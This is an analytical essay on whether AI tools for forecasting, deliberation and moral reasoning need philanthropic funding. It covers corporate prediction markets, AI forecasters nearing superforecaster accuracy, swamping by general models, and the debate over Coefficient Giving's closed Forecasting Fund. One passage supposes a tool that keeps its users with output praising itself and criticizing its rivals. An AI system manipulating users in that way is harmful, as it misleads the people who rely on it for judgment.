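Spillovers can't explain every case of weak demand. A company that forecasts its own sales or deadlines keeps nearly all of the benefit, so it should be willing to pay for any method that works. Several large companies have tried prediction markets among their employees, and the results are a useful test of that expectation.

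In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic-materials company. These markets had fewer traders than a public exchange, and employees might have had reasons to want a certain price. Even so, the markets forecast more accurately than the companies' own experts at all three firms. They reduced the mean squared error by up to 25%, which is equivalent to making the typical error up to about 13% smaller. Google's employees were too optimistic about Google, but such biases generally shrank over time, and more experienced traders bet against them.

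Companies were slow to adopt internal prediction markets, even though these had beaten their experts' forecasts. Google opened its first in 2005 and later let it lapse. Dan Schwarz, then an engineer there, started another in 2020. He later founded FutureSearch, whose AI agents make forecasts without a crowd of employees.

The evidence on why companies' internal prediction markets fade is mostly anecdotal. Robin Hanson, an economist who has advised companies on these markets, argues that they threaten managers. A manager whose project is late can normally say that nobody saw the delay coming. She can't say that if the whole company has seen a market put the chance of finishing on time at 20% for three months. The company benefits from the earlier warning, but the manager loses her excuse. She may also be the person who decides whether the market continues.

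Another, simpler explanation is that a 13% smaller error is worth money only if somebody would act differently because of it. Ford can build fewer cars when it expects to sell fewer, so a better sales forecast has an obvious use. Many other questions are interesting to bet on, but their answers wouldn't change any decision. Employees who trade for fun or small prizes will answer those just as readily, so a market can be busy and accurate without affecting what the company does. A similar doubt about usefulness underlies the dispute over charitable funding for forecasting.

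Both explanations suggest that accuracy alone won't create demand. AI removes some of the obstacles, because it doesn't need volunteers and can answer a question on the day a decision depends on it. A manager can also ask it in private, which makes her more likely to ask but also lets her ignore an unwelcome answer without anyone finding out. The old markets made that difficult.

### Forecasting, deliberation and moral reasoning compared

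The market comes closer to supplying forecasting than deliberation or moral reasoning, particularly forecasts of events within about a year that people want to bet on or insure against. Traders, companies and individuals pay for these forecasts, and some of the results are public. Demand falls as questions become more distant, more conditional or more important to people who aren't customers. A funder would add more by commissioning forecasts on those questions and publishing them with their reasoning than by supporting another general forecasting product.

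Fewer customers pay for deliberation tools than for forecasts. Companies in contract disputes already pay mediators because they know roughly what a lawsuit would cost, and an AI negotiator that settled a dispute sooner could charge part of the saving. Group deliberation is harder to price because it has no comparable alternative with a known cost. An employer can also use a survey, or a simulation of one, to learn what its staff think without promising to act on the results. Staff who have spent weeks reaching a decision together will expect the employer to act on it. The obvious remaining customers are public bodies, whose purchasing rules differ from those of companies.

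Moral reasoning has hardly any market of its own. People pay therapists, executive coaches and clergy, but usually for comfort, success or belonging, and better moral judgment is at most part of what they are buying. Anyone who just wants to talk through a dilemma can ask a general chatbot for free. A specialized coach would have to be noticeably better to justify a separate price, which is difficult for a credence good, whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using it.

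Hospitals are a partial exception, since many American hospitals have ethics committees that advise doctors and families on cases such as whether to continue life support. Hospitals generally treat the cost as overhead and don't bill patients. They keep the committees partly because accreditation rules require some process for handling ethical disputes. The first reliable buyers of moral reasoning tools might therefore be institutions that have to show they considered a question carefully, though buyers who only need to show it may settle for a tool that just produces the paperwork.

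## Whether better general models will supply these tools anyway

Work on products that sell can also produce tools that nobody will pay for. A model that spends a day on a software project has to search through documents, find conflicts between them and change its plan, much as a policy analyst does. A model that writes better reports for law firms should also be better at summarizing a public debate and setting out each side's arguments. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on such improvements, and anyone who builds on their models benefits as soon as a new one comes out.

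Dedicated work on epistemic and strategic applications may therefore achieve very little. A developer might spend a year writing software to make up for weaknesses in today's models, only for the next model not to have them. In their appendices for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt cite the precedent of earlier translation programs, which deep learning made obsolete. A charity that had waited would have got a better translator for free. If better models make most of these tools obsolete too, the third premise is false, and weak demand is no reason to fund them.

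### AI forecasters against the best people

Forecasting is the best test of this objection because researchers have been comparing AI with expert forecasters for two years. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions about future events. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from data such as economic statistics and share prices. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better.

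General models improved steadily on this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the median public forecast fell from second place to 22nd over about the same period. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, a little more than a year of progress at that pace. The institute extended the trend and expected AI to catch up in November 2026.

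AI caught up with superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters still led the best system, from the company Cassi AI, but if the two were equally accurate, chance would give the superforecasters a lead at least that large 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so the evidence of equality is weaker. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. On questions generated from databases, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking that requires at least 225 resolved questions.

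Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this result. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts date from 2024, when superforecasters answered 200 questions, mostly alone and with little chance to update. Teams that discuss a question do better. The institute has to estimate how those people would have done on later questions, and acknowledges that the estimate gets less reliable with time.

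Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. When GPT-4.5 was given the market price, its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) compared ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with the prices they saw. Of those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price and none reliably did better, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. An AI that can only match a market is little help on questions without one, which are the questions a charity would most want answered. But copying can't explain why AI does so well on database questions, most of which have no betting price to copy.

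Metaculus runs a fairer contest. Its professionals forecast during the same season as the bots. They have three days for each question and can see and discuss each other's forecasts, while the bots get an hour and a half and can't see what the professionals think. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring contest, which compared the teams on 99 questions. The table combines that result with results from the other seasons, which Wilson listed in December along with the summer results. A negative score means the professionals were ahead.

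| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome a 57% chance and the professionals gave it 70%. At −0.26, the two forecasts would be almost identical. In summer, four out of ten professionals were still better than any single bot, down from nine out of ten in spring.

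This has changed the minds of some skeptics. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. (He has been working with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts.)

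### How much of the gain came from general models

Most leading AI forecasters combine a general model with a scaffold, so their scores alone don't show how much each part contributes. Metaculus also enters its own plain bots, which give different models the same short prompt and news summary. The best of these came second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th out of 173 by spring 2026. Scaffolds apparently added little until models became good enough to use them.

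The estimate that a good scaffold is worth nine months of base-model progress also comes from Metaculus' *FutureEval* research. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Leading base models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the lead equaled 6 to 12 months of progress.

On a rough estimate from the same figures, general models directly supplied perhaps 40 to 60% of the bot team's improvement between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring 2026 tournament. Over those months, about nine in all, base models would have gained 8 points and scaffolds would have added 5 to 11, for a total of 13 to 19. The team actually gained just under 19. General models also contributed to the rest of the improvement, since the scaffolds needed capable models.

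The third premise looks false for questions that resolve within months. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models about six months behind specialized forecasters and expects them to match the best people by the end of the year. Specialized forecasters are also cheap to build. Hobbyists competing for shares of a $50,000 prize pool made seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament. A foundation that funded another all-purpose forecaster would get a tool 6 to 12 months ahead of a plain chatbot and perhaps no better than a hobbyist's bot.

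General models are less impressive on other kinds of forecast. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there told Alexander that they still rated AI below the top superforecasters at this, but expected it to improve gradually as models get better. Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, the best people and programs gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, before the end of the year, and it has since solved one.

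Causal questions, such as whether a Democratic victory would itself cause the crash, are harder still. An AI could forecast hundreds of combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in who won, but nobody can rerun an election to check the answer. The institute is testing AI on Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the effect. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the experiment could at least show how much worse AI does on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

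There is even less reason to expect deliberation tools and moral reasoning aids to improve as short-range forecasters did. Forecasting improved with the help of a reliable training signal that the other two lack.

### What a better model would leave standing

Funders who accept the objection for some tools still need a way to tell which work will last. Finnveden proposed two tests for this in his 2024 article for Forethought.

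One test is whether the work makes use of computing power or depends on knowledge that people build in by hand. It comes from what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods that can use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that encode what experts know. A scaffold encodes one expert's routine if it makes a model estimate a base rate, then list arguments, then adjust its estimate. Finnveden expects later AI forecasters to move freely between such steps, as people do. A program that writes and resolves forecasting questions automatically does better on this test, because more computing power produces more questions to train on.

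The other test is whether somebody with more money will do the work better. Finnveden advises against trying to make AI generally better at long tasks or at using websites designed for people, since the whole industry wants both. His example of automatic question-writing passes this test less clearly than it did in 2024, because trading firms and forecasting start-ups now have good commercial reasons to build such programs, though they may keep them private. He also suggests experiments on which kinds of argument help people reach the truth when they can't easily check the answer, and that example has held up better.

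Work that fails both tests can still have some value. The people who did it may be able to improve the next generation of models faster, and a tool that starts making forecasts early will have a longer track record when a government has to decide whether to trust it. An early demonstration might also persuade AI companies and governments to invest. Finnveden is unsure about this last benefit, because officials may judge what AI can do from their general impression of a chatbot, even after seeing a specialized demonstration.

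### Swamping and the value of a short lead

When larger commercial efforts or better general models overtake an investment, its effect disappears. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call this swamping, and their appendices for Forethought describe several ways it can happen. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. A funded project may displace one that a company would have started, so progress returns to where it would have been as soon as the grant ends. Automation may later make the same work so cheap that paying for it now achieves little.

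They reply that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that funders can choose work that won't be swamped quickly, such as tools with few paying customers and anything that needs people's time. They prefer general assets like high-quality datasets to scaffolds written for one model, because a dataset is more likely to remain useful when models change.

An example shows how much swamping costs. Suppose a $1 million grant delivers a tool in month 6 that the market would deliver in month 18. The public has it 12 months earlier, so the grant is worthwhile if the tool produces at least $83,000 of benefit a month. If a general model matches the tool in month 12, the gain falls to 6 months, and the benefit has to be $167,000 a month. For a grant of *C* that delivers a tool in month *d*, where the market would match it in month *m* and a general model in month *g*, the monthly benefit has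 to be at least

*C* / (min(*m*, *g*) − *d*).

Swamping also makes delays more damaging. If only the market is competing with the project, finishing three months late, in month 9, raises the required benefit by a third, to $111,000. If a general model will arrive in month 12, the same delay doubles the required benefit to $333,000, and a project that finishes after month 12 gains nothing.

The formula treats every month as equally valuable, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's case for short leads depends on some months mattering more than others. If most of a tool's value comes from its use in one round of treaty talks in month 9, a general model that arrives in month 12 reduces that value very little.

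Their Forethought article gives two reasons why a few months might matter more now than usual. AI is improving so quickly that a tool built on the newest models could be far more capable than one a few months behind. A small speed-up could also change which of two technologies arrives first. Governments might get a reliable way to verify an AI treaty shortly before the systems the treaty would restrict arrive, instead of shortly after. A brief lead may also compound, for example if an early tool produces data that developers use to train a better one.

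The weakness of this argument is that funders have to know in advance when the crucial time will be, and almost any applicant can say that an important decision is coming soon. The claim is more convincing when the decision has a set date, as an election or a treaty conference does, and the people making it have agreed to use the tool.

That agreement matters because a general model doesn't replace a tool as soon as it can do the job. Somebody has to introduce it to the negotiators, connect it to their documents and convince both sides that it is neutral. If this takes six months, a model that could match the funded tool in month 12 doesn't replace it until month 18, which restores the grant's full 12 months. The funded tool needs the same preparation, so the delay helps only if its developers have begun early.

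### When AI does the development

Getting people to use a tool may become a larger part of the job. If AI takes over research and software development, as Forethought expects in *AI for AI for Epistemics*, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. The scarce inputs will then be computing power, people's trust and ways of checking quality. The hobbyists' success at Metaculus gives this some support, since one person with good models can already compete with a company. However, how soon AI will take over the rest of the work is a guess.

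Forethought expects AI companies, governments and the largest foundations to have the advantage in computing power. A charity with $1 million can't outspend them, but it might persuade them to put some of their computing power into these tools and help them choose which to build. An AI company that set aside 1% of its chips for this work could easily do more than all the grants for scaffolds. Persuading one would be hard, because all its other projects need chips too.

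Trust takes longer to build, and users may come to trust the wrong tool. An early but mediocre product might attract users, then keep them with output that praises it and criticizes its rivals. Forethought calls this trust lock-in and worries about it most for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one currently takes editorial judgment and expert knowledge, which responsible organizations tend to have more of, but once computing power is enough, propagandists can buy the same ability.

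Forethought nevertheless favors getting some tools into use early, even before they are very good, and sees no clear reason why that would make lock-in more likely. Some product will be first in any case, and if careful developers hold back for fear of lock-in, a less careful one will get the advantage. The argument is reasonable, but funders would have to be able to tell which developers are careful. Forethought's answer is to support tools whose inner workings outsiders can inspect, so that people can settle a dispute about a tool by examining it.

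For most funders, this would mean paying for less code. A small foundation could publish independent tests of large companies' tools, which should cost less than building competitors. It could also start collecting human judgments, which AI can't speed up. The foundation might get more ordinary software for its money by waiting until AI can write it cheaply, unless the tool is needed urgently. Forethought warns against waiting until everything is cheap, because the decisions that most needed good advice may already have been made.

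### Whether this would speed up AI in general

Some people who worry about dangerous AI object to this funding because it could bring more powerful AI sooner and leave less time to prepare. In their appendices for Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that whether it would do so depends on the tool. A negotiation aid has little to do with core AI research. It might attract investment by adding to the excitement about AI, but it would also occupy talented people who might otherwise work on more general systems. They expect the net effect to be very small.

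OpenAI alone spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025. If its progress were proportional to spending, an extra $1 million would bring its next model forward by less than half an hour. This estimate doesn't hold if a grant pays for an idea that every AI company then copies, because an idea's effect has no fixed relation to its cost.

The worry is therefore more serious for new training methods than for finished tools. A method for teaching AI to make sound judgments from incomplete evidence would improve forecasts, but it could also help an AI company choose its experiments. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that such work could noticeably speed up AI progress, and that funders should weigh this against the benefit of having the application earlier. They add that the world will lose more by giving up useful applications as AI takes over more of its important work.

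Swamping limits this danger too. If AI companies would have found a method within six months anyway, funding it can't bring general AI forward by more than six months. But advocates of funding can't dismiss those months, because their own case depends on how much a few months can matter. They have to show that having the tool sooner matters more than having less time to prepare for general AI. That is fairly easy to show for a negotiation aid or an independent test of chatbots, and much harder for a general method of training judgment.

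## Philanthropic funding and the dispute over its results

A charity can still pay someone to build a tool that customers won't pay for and general models won't soon replace. The fourth premise is that charities, governments and AI companies haven't done nearly enough of this. Charitable spending is the easiest of the three to check, because foundations publish many of their grants. Critics also find their best material there, because one large funder paid for forecasting for years and people disagree about whether the money achieved anything.

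### The Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, made forecasting grants for several years before it had a forecasting team. Its AI governance staff handled the subject until early 2024, when forecasting became a separate program with two full-time employees, according to *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024). Benjamin Tereick, who led the program, wanted more decision-makers to use forecasts, and he wanted to supply forecasts on questions that could plausibly change their decisions. He said he didn't yet know which kinds of project were most promising.

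The program, later called the Forecasting Fund, lasted just over two years. Coefficient Giving closed it on March 30, 2026, without giving a reason in its notice, and says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Tereick had expected a longer trial. When readers questioned the program in the comments on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024), his forum copy of the announcement, he wrote about whether the funder would consider it a success in five to ten years.

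Coefficient Giving wasn't short of money when it closed the Forecasting Fund. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published less than three weeks before the closure, reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. Nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026. The letter describes moving money toward whichever fund does more good per dollar, which would be a natural reason to close a weak one. But the letter doesn't mention the Forecasting Fund, and the change may have been partly administrative. Forecasting grants now have to compete directly with other AI grants, so the ones that get funded may be more useful.

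### Where the grants went

The largest award went to the Forecasting Research Institute. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, lists it as $10,080,000 over three years in *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025). The total comes to $34.1 million when it includes two grants to AI companies and earlier entries that a reader copied from the funder's grants database into the discussion of Tereick's announcement.

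| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A security research laboratory at the University of Maryland | $8.0 million over two years | Two forecasting platforms for policymakers |
| Metaculus | $5.5 million in May 2022 and $3.0 million later | Its forecasting site |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $275,000 in October 2021, $6.3 million in December 2022 and $10.1 million in February 2025 | Research on forecasting methods and on catastrophic risks |
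| Mantic | $610,000 | Research to make language models forecast better, and to apply them to AI governance |
| FutureSearch | $356,000 | Research on writing forecasting questions automatically |

This list is incomplete, but it shows what kind of work the funder preferred. About half of the money went to platforms where people make forecasts and about half to the Forecasting Research Institute. Open Philanthropy's grants to Mantic and to FutureSearch, which had to make its results free to the public, come to $966,000, less than 3% of the total. The institute has also spent a good deal on AI, including ForecastBench, but that counts as research about tools. The best-known charitable program in this field has therefore mostly supported human forecasting.

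The fund's grants in 2025 totaled $15.9 million, according to an outside tally. The February award to the Forecasting Research Institute would account for nearly two-thirds of that if the tally counts it in full. Counting only one year of the three-year award, about $3.4 million, would lower the 2025 total to $9.2 million. Even $15.9 million is less than 1.6% of what Coefficient Giving directed that year, and about a tenth of the $157 million it gave to technical AI safety. Tereick made a similar comparison in 2024, when forecasting had received about 1% of the funder's spending. He argued that the field didn't need to become an enormous industry to justify so small a share.

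### The call for AI tools

The fund's last large initiative, a call for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, was the one most relevant to AI tools. The planned $8 million to $10 million would have paid for between 8 and 100 projects at the expected grant sizes. Coefficient Giving scaled the call back in February 2026 but kept reviewing proposals. Its notices give no final total, so outsiders can't tell how much of the planned amount it paid. Another fund might also have paid for some of the proposals, and those grants would look like ordinary AI safety spending.

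Even at full size, the call wouldn't have corrected the market's imbalance very well. The team was more confident about AI forecasting than about other reasoning tools and expected to fund more of it, although companies neglect forecasting the least of all epistemic applications. The call's examples included some tools the market supplies poorly, such as software that breaks a vague question about a policy's effects into parts a forecaster can answer. Deliberation had a smaller place, with tools that help two sides of an argument communicate, and no example dealt with moral reasoning. The funder also tried to avoid encouraging more agentic AI (AI that acts on its own), and this might have counted against a program that negotiates for its user.

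The selection criteria reflect what the funder had learned from earlier grants, or at least what it worried about. The funder asked how likely a project was to work and how much it would affect high-stakes decisions. Applicants could strengthen their case by showing that decision-makers wanted the tool, or by pointing to software of their own that was built for many users. For-profit companies had to meet a higher standard than nonprofits.

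### Paying people instead of projects

Some funding for this field can't be used to build tools. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research center at the University of Washington, describes a rolling funding call from Coefficient Giving that covers both forecasting and "AI for epistemics". The call funds programs and events, such as fellowships, courses and conferences, so a group could apply for money to teach people about fact-checking software but not to write it.

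The Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship was an exception because it paid people to work on AI for human reasoning. Stipends were $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks, so ten fellows cost $250,000 to $500,000 before staff, offices and computing. That is about as much as one medium-sized grant under Coefficient Giving's call. A funder who doesn't know which ideas are good may well do better by funding ten short attempts than one long project.

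A twelve-week fellowship is long enough to build a prototype, especially now that AI writes much of the code, but rarely long enough to get a public agency to adopt the software. Its lasting value therefore depends on whether someone else funds the next few years of work. Prototypes of AI forecasters are no longer scarce, partly because Metaculus tournaments attract hobbyists who build them. A fellowship probably adds more in areas without such tournaments, like tools for town debates.

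### Abramovitch's case against more funding

Soon after the Forecasting Fund closed, Marcus Abramovitch argued that effective altruists should stop treating forecasting as a major cause. Much of the money in this field comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation. Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on the betting site Manifold for about a year and had won tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He had made the same argument in 2024, in the discussion under Tereick's announcement.

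Abramovitch begins his argument with the amount spent, which he puts at nearly $100 million from effective altruist donors. The grants in the table from before 2025 and the reported total for 2025 add up to about $39 million. The rest would have to come from Coefficient Giving's 2024 grants, its smaller grants, and other donors and investors. That is possible, but he lists recipients without giving an exact sum for each, so the figure is hard to verify. His argument doesn't depend on it, because $39 million would also be a good reason to stop if it had produced nothing.

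He expects that much money to produce results donors can see. He says other philanthropy has freed hundreds of millions of hens from cages, and that one charity's bed nets have saved about 200,000 people from dying of malaria. He knows of no comparable case in which a forecast demonstrably improved an important decision. He thinks funders started with a method they liked and then looked for a problem it might solve, much as blockchain enthusiasts did.

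Funders sometimes accept many failures for the sake of a rare, enormous success. Abramovitch replies that this approach also requires them to stop funding projects that haven't succeeded. It is hard to know when to do so. Coefficient Giving's letter describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a summer program in AI safety that began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The program now trains groups of about 100 and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. A skeptic could have dismissed it in its first year, but it could soon count its graduates and the jobs they got. Forecasting charities have had trouble finding an equally simple measure.

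Abramovitch also thinks the choice of projects shows a lack of demand. He argues that funders who really needed forecasts would have hired teams of forecasters or subsidized markets on important questions, but that most of the money went to platforms and software. He made a stronger version of this claim in 2024, and Tereick replied that it was directionally right but overstated. The grants in the table support Tereick, since platforms received about half of the total. Even so, half is a lot to spend on forecasting platforms when the funder's stated aim was to improve decisions.

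Finally, he suggests that forecasting survives because it is fun. It resembles a game, it rewards people for being right when others are wrong, and it feels like useful work. This may explain why a community would overrate forecasting, but it isn't evidence that forecasts are useless, since many scientists also enjoy their work.

### Rosenberg's reply

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, answered that forecasting research had already influenced important decisions, though he was unsure whether it would be useful enough in the future. His organization depends on this funding, a conflict he disclosed at the start. Abramovitch replied that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overestimate its value.

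Much of Rosenberg's evidence is confidential, but the institute has shown case studies to its funders and asked them to judge the value of its work. He says the institute has informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will adopt as its models become more capable. He says it has also advised senior American national security officials and informed research at British and American agencies.

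Confidentiality is a reasonable excuse, since an AI company has little reason to reveal how it assessed a weakness in its own safeguards. But it leaves outsiders relying on the people with the most to gain from a favorable verdict. The funders have seen more, so their behavior might be indirect evidence, but it is mixed. Coefficient Giving gave the institute its largest grant in 2025, then closed the fund a year later while promising to keep making key forecasting grants.

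The best example that Rosenberg could discuss publicly concerns benchmarks. In the institute's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists predicted that AI would soon reach the maximum score on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also found that people's disagreements about AI's effects had little to do with progress on those benchmarks. Rosenberg says these findings helped persuade Coefficient Giving to launch a call for better benchmarks, and the call cites the tournament.

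This partly answers Abramovitch's challenge, since it is an example of a decision in which, according to the public citation, the forecasts played a role. However, the institute's own funder made the decision, and it already believed in forecasting. Nobody has shown that the call wouldn't have happened anyway, or that the resulting benchmarks led to better choices about AI.

Rosenberg also points to citations in the International AI Safety Report, RAND reports and several leading newspapers and magazines. Citations show that people read the research, but a reader may have quoted a number that supported a view she already held, and a report can cite a forecast that did not affect its recommendations.

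Rosenberg's broadest examples are predictions about when very capable AI will arrive. These have affected people's careers and a great deal of giving, as one commenter argued in 2024. But most of the predictions he mentions, such as the scenario *AI 2027* and statements by the head of Anthropic, came from small groups or individuals with strong opinions, not from forecasting platforms. These examples show that people will act on forecasts about AI, but not that grants to platforms produced the forecasts people acted on, or that the influence was good.

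### Influence in the right direction

One critic of Rosenberg's reply called it absurd that superforecasters in the institute's tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI at only about 1%. Companies that took such low estimates seriously might have adopted weaker policies as a result. Rosenberg responded that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That agreement is only partly reassuring, because both groups could be wrong.

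Their record on AI progress is a weakness. Rosenberg says the accuracy of both superforecasters and specialists has disappointed him, because they have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. Coefficient Giving agrees in its letter that new models reached benchmarks much faster than most of them predicted, though specialists did somewhat better than superforecasters. A government that had planned around these forecasts would have prepared too slowly. But these errors are known only because the forecasts were written down, and most commentators on AI never face such a test. The institute now hopes to use its records to identify the people who predict AI best.

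Rosenberg objects to comparing his work with bed nets. He would compare it with think tanks and public research organizations such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to trace. This describes the work fairly but doesn't help much in judging its value, because he also says that most attempts to evaluate think tanks have disappointed him. Forecasting could do as well as the average think tank and still be a poor use of a donation.

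Another commenter noticed that almost all of Rosenberg's examples concern AI. If forecasting is a branch of AI safety, it has to do more good than the other AI safety projects that could use the same money. Rosenberg broadly accepted this, and said that measuring AI's progress and risks deserves its own place in the AI portfolio. Coefficient Giving's decision to move forecasting grants into its AI fund fits that view, though it may have had other reasons. The move leaves forecasters who work on poverty or public health without an obvious new funder.

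### A test that could settle it

A randomized trial could measure whether forecasts improve decisions. A researcher who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said in the discussion that she knew of no such trial but was working on one. A trial might give forecasts to a randomly chosen half of a foundation's grantmaking teams and later compare the results of the two groups' grants. Coefficient Giving already has useful data, because its grantmakers often predict the outcomes of their own grants. It has published a report on how accurate those predictions were, but the more important question here is whether making them led to better grants.

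The same researcher was confident that she and her colleagues could name organizations that take some interest in forecasts and together spend more than $100 billion a year, but she expected the vast majority to do nothing substantive with them. She proposed measuring what share of the money forecasts inform and how much they change its use. If forecasts informed 1% of $100 billion and made that money 1% more useful, the gain would be $10 million a year, less than the reported total for the Forecasting Fund in 2025. If they made it 5% more useful, the gain would be $50 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so the organizations' total spending is, by itself, weak evidence of how much forecasting is worth.

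Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. Even a small improvement in decisions would then cover their cost. But cheaper AI forecasts would also weaken the case for further grants to platforms that rely on human volunteers, which received much of the disputed money. Abramovitch's criticism applies most strongly to those platforms. It applies less to AI forecasters, which have received little of the money, and hardly at all to deliberation tools or moral reasoning aids, which have no comparable history of grants to judge.

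### Money, projects or users

The history of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, suggests how several shortages can combine. Ozzie Gooen founded it in 2019 to make software for researchers, including Squiggle, a programming language for estimates with uncertain numbers. Abramovitch cites Squiggle as an example of misplaced spending, whereas Coefficient Giving's call listed as useful existing work a version that uses AI to write the estimates. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026) announced that QURI would stop developing software and doing research. Gooen was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind.

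Money was part of the problem. Gooen says fundraising was hard even though QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million a year, and that its computing budget had recently held him back. QURI's supporters included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, but most funders in the movement now concentrate on technical AI safety or biological risks. The FTX Future Fund and the Forecasting Fund, which had taken an interest in his kind of work, both closed fairly quickly. This instability makes it hard for a founder to hire people for a five-year project, since the most likely funder may close after two years.

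Squiggle also had few users. Gooen had considered turning it into a business but concluded that the market was small and that he would probably have had to change the product to reach a larger one. He was unsure whether Squiggle was still valuable enough to support a large company as language models grew more powerful. Squiggle fits the second and third premises because most of its likely users were researchers whose work might benefit other people, few of them could pay much, and better general models were reducing the need for it.

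A funder could preserve existing tools for very little money. QURI has enough to maintain its main programs for at least four years. But developing new tools requires people who have much better offers elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's letter says that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies. The same must be true of some people who could build the best epistemic tools.

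Funders can be short of staff. A commenter on Tereick's announcement recalled being told in January 2023 that the funder would make no new forecasting grants until it hired someone to lead the work. In its letter, Coefficient Giving still describes grantmakers' time as scarce. Small experimental projects suffer most, because a $200,000 grant to an unknown team can take as long to investigate as a much larger grant to a familiar one. EA Funds has hired a full-time team for its new Transformative AI Fund, which may help a little if the team takes an interest in these tools.

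Forecasting now seems to be limited mainly by a shortage of people who will change a decision because of a forecast. Good forecasters are already available at little cost, and the field has received large sums. More money would help most if it paid for fitting forecasts to real decisions. In 2024, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who has worked on several forecasting projects, thought forecasting platforms had shown little public benefit for their cost. He was more excited about AI products for forecasting and reasoning, but doubted that even accurate AI would convince people on subjects where their beliefs depend on status or loyalty.

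A funder could respond by offering pull funding, which pays for results, such as through a prize or a promise to buy. Grants are push funding because they are paid before there are results. Suppose a foundation promised $500,000 to any team whose tool a public agency had used in ten real decisions. Developers would have to find out what officials need before writing much code. The agency might agree to use a mediocre tool just to help the developers, so the foundation would also have to check whether anyone had taken the output seriously.

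Lack of money may still be the main constraint on tools for deliberation and moral reasoning, which have fewer customers than forecasting tools and a much shorter record of grants. The disappointing results of forecasting platforms don't show that funders have already tried the rest of the field. But there is no good reason to assume that deliberation and moral reasoning tools will do better, because they have the same difficulty finding users and weaker evidence that they work.

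### New wealth from AI companies

Philanthropic funding could soon grow a great deal as people who own shares in AI companies become rich enough to give money away. Coefficient Giving expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as in 2024. It has also raised its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective global health programs, from $175 million to $1 billion. It gave the expected growth in future donations as a reason.

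So far, little of this seems to have reached epistemic tools. Gooen thought money from Anthropic and similar sources might well change the situation but said he hadn't seen it happen yet. The GiveWell decision suggests that new money goes first to charities with strong evidence and the capacity to spend more. The increase alone, which went to such charities, is about 50 times what the Forecasting Fund reportedly granted in 2025. Technical AI safety, whose funding from Coefficient Giving more than tripled in a year, also had a long list of projects ready. A donor who wanted to spend $50 million on deliberation tools next year would have trouble finding enough teams to fund.

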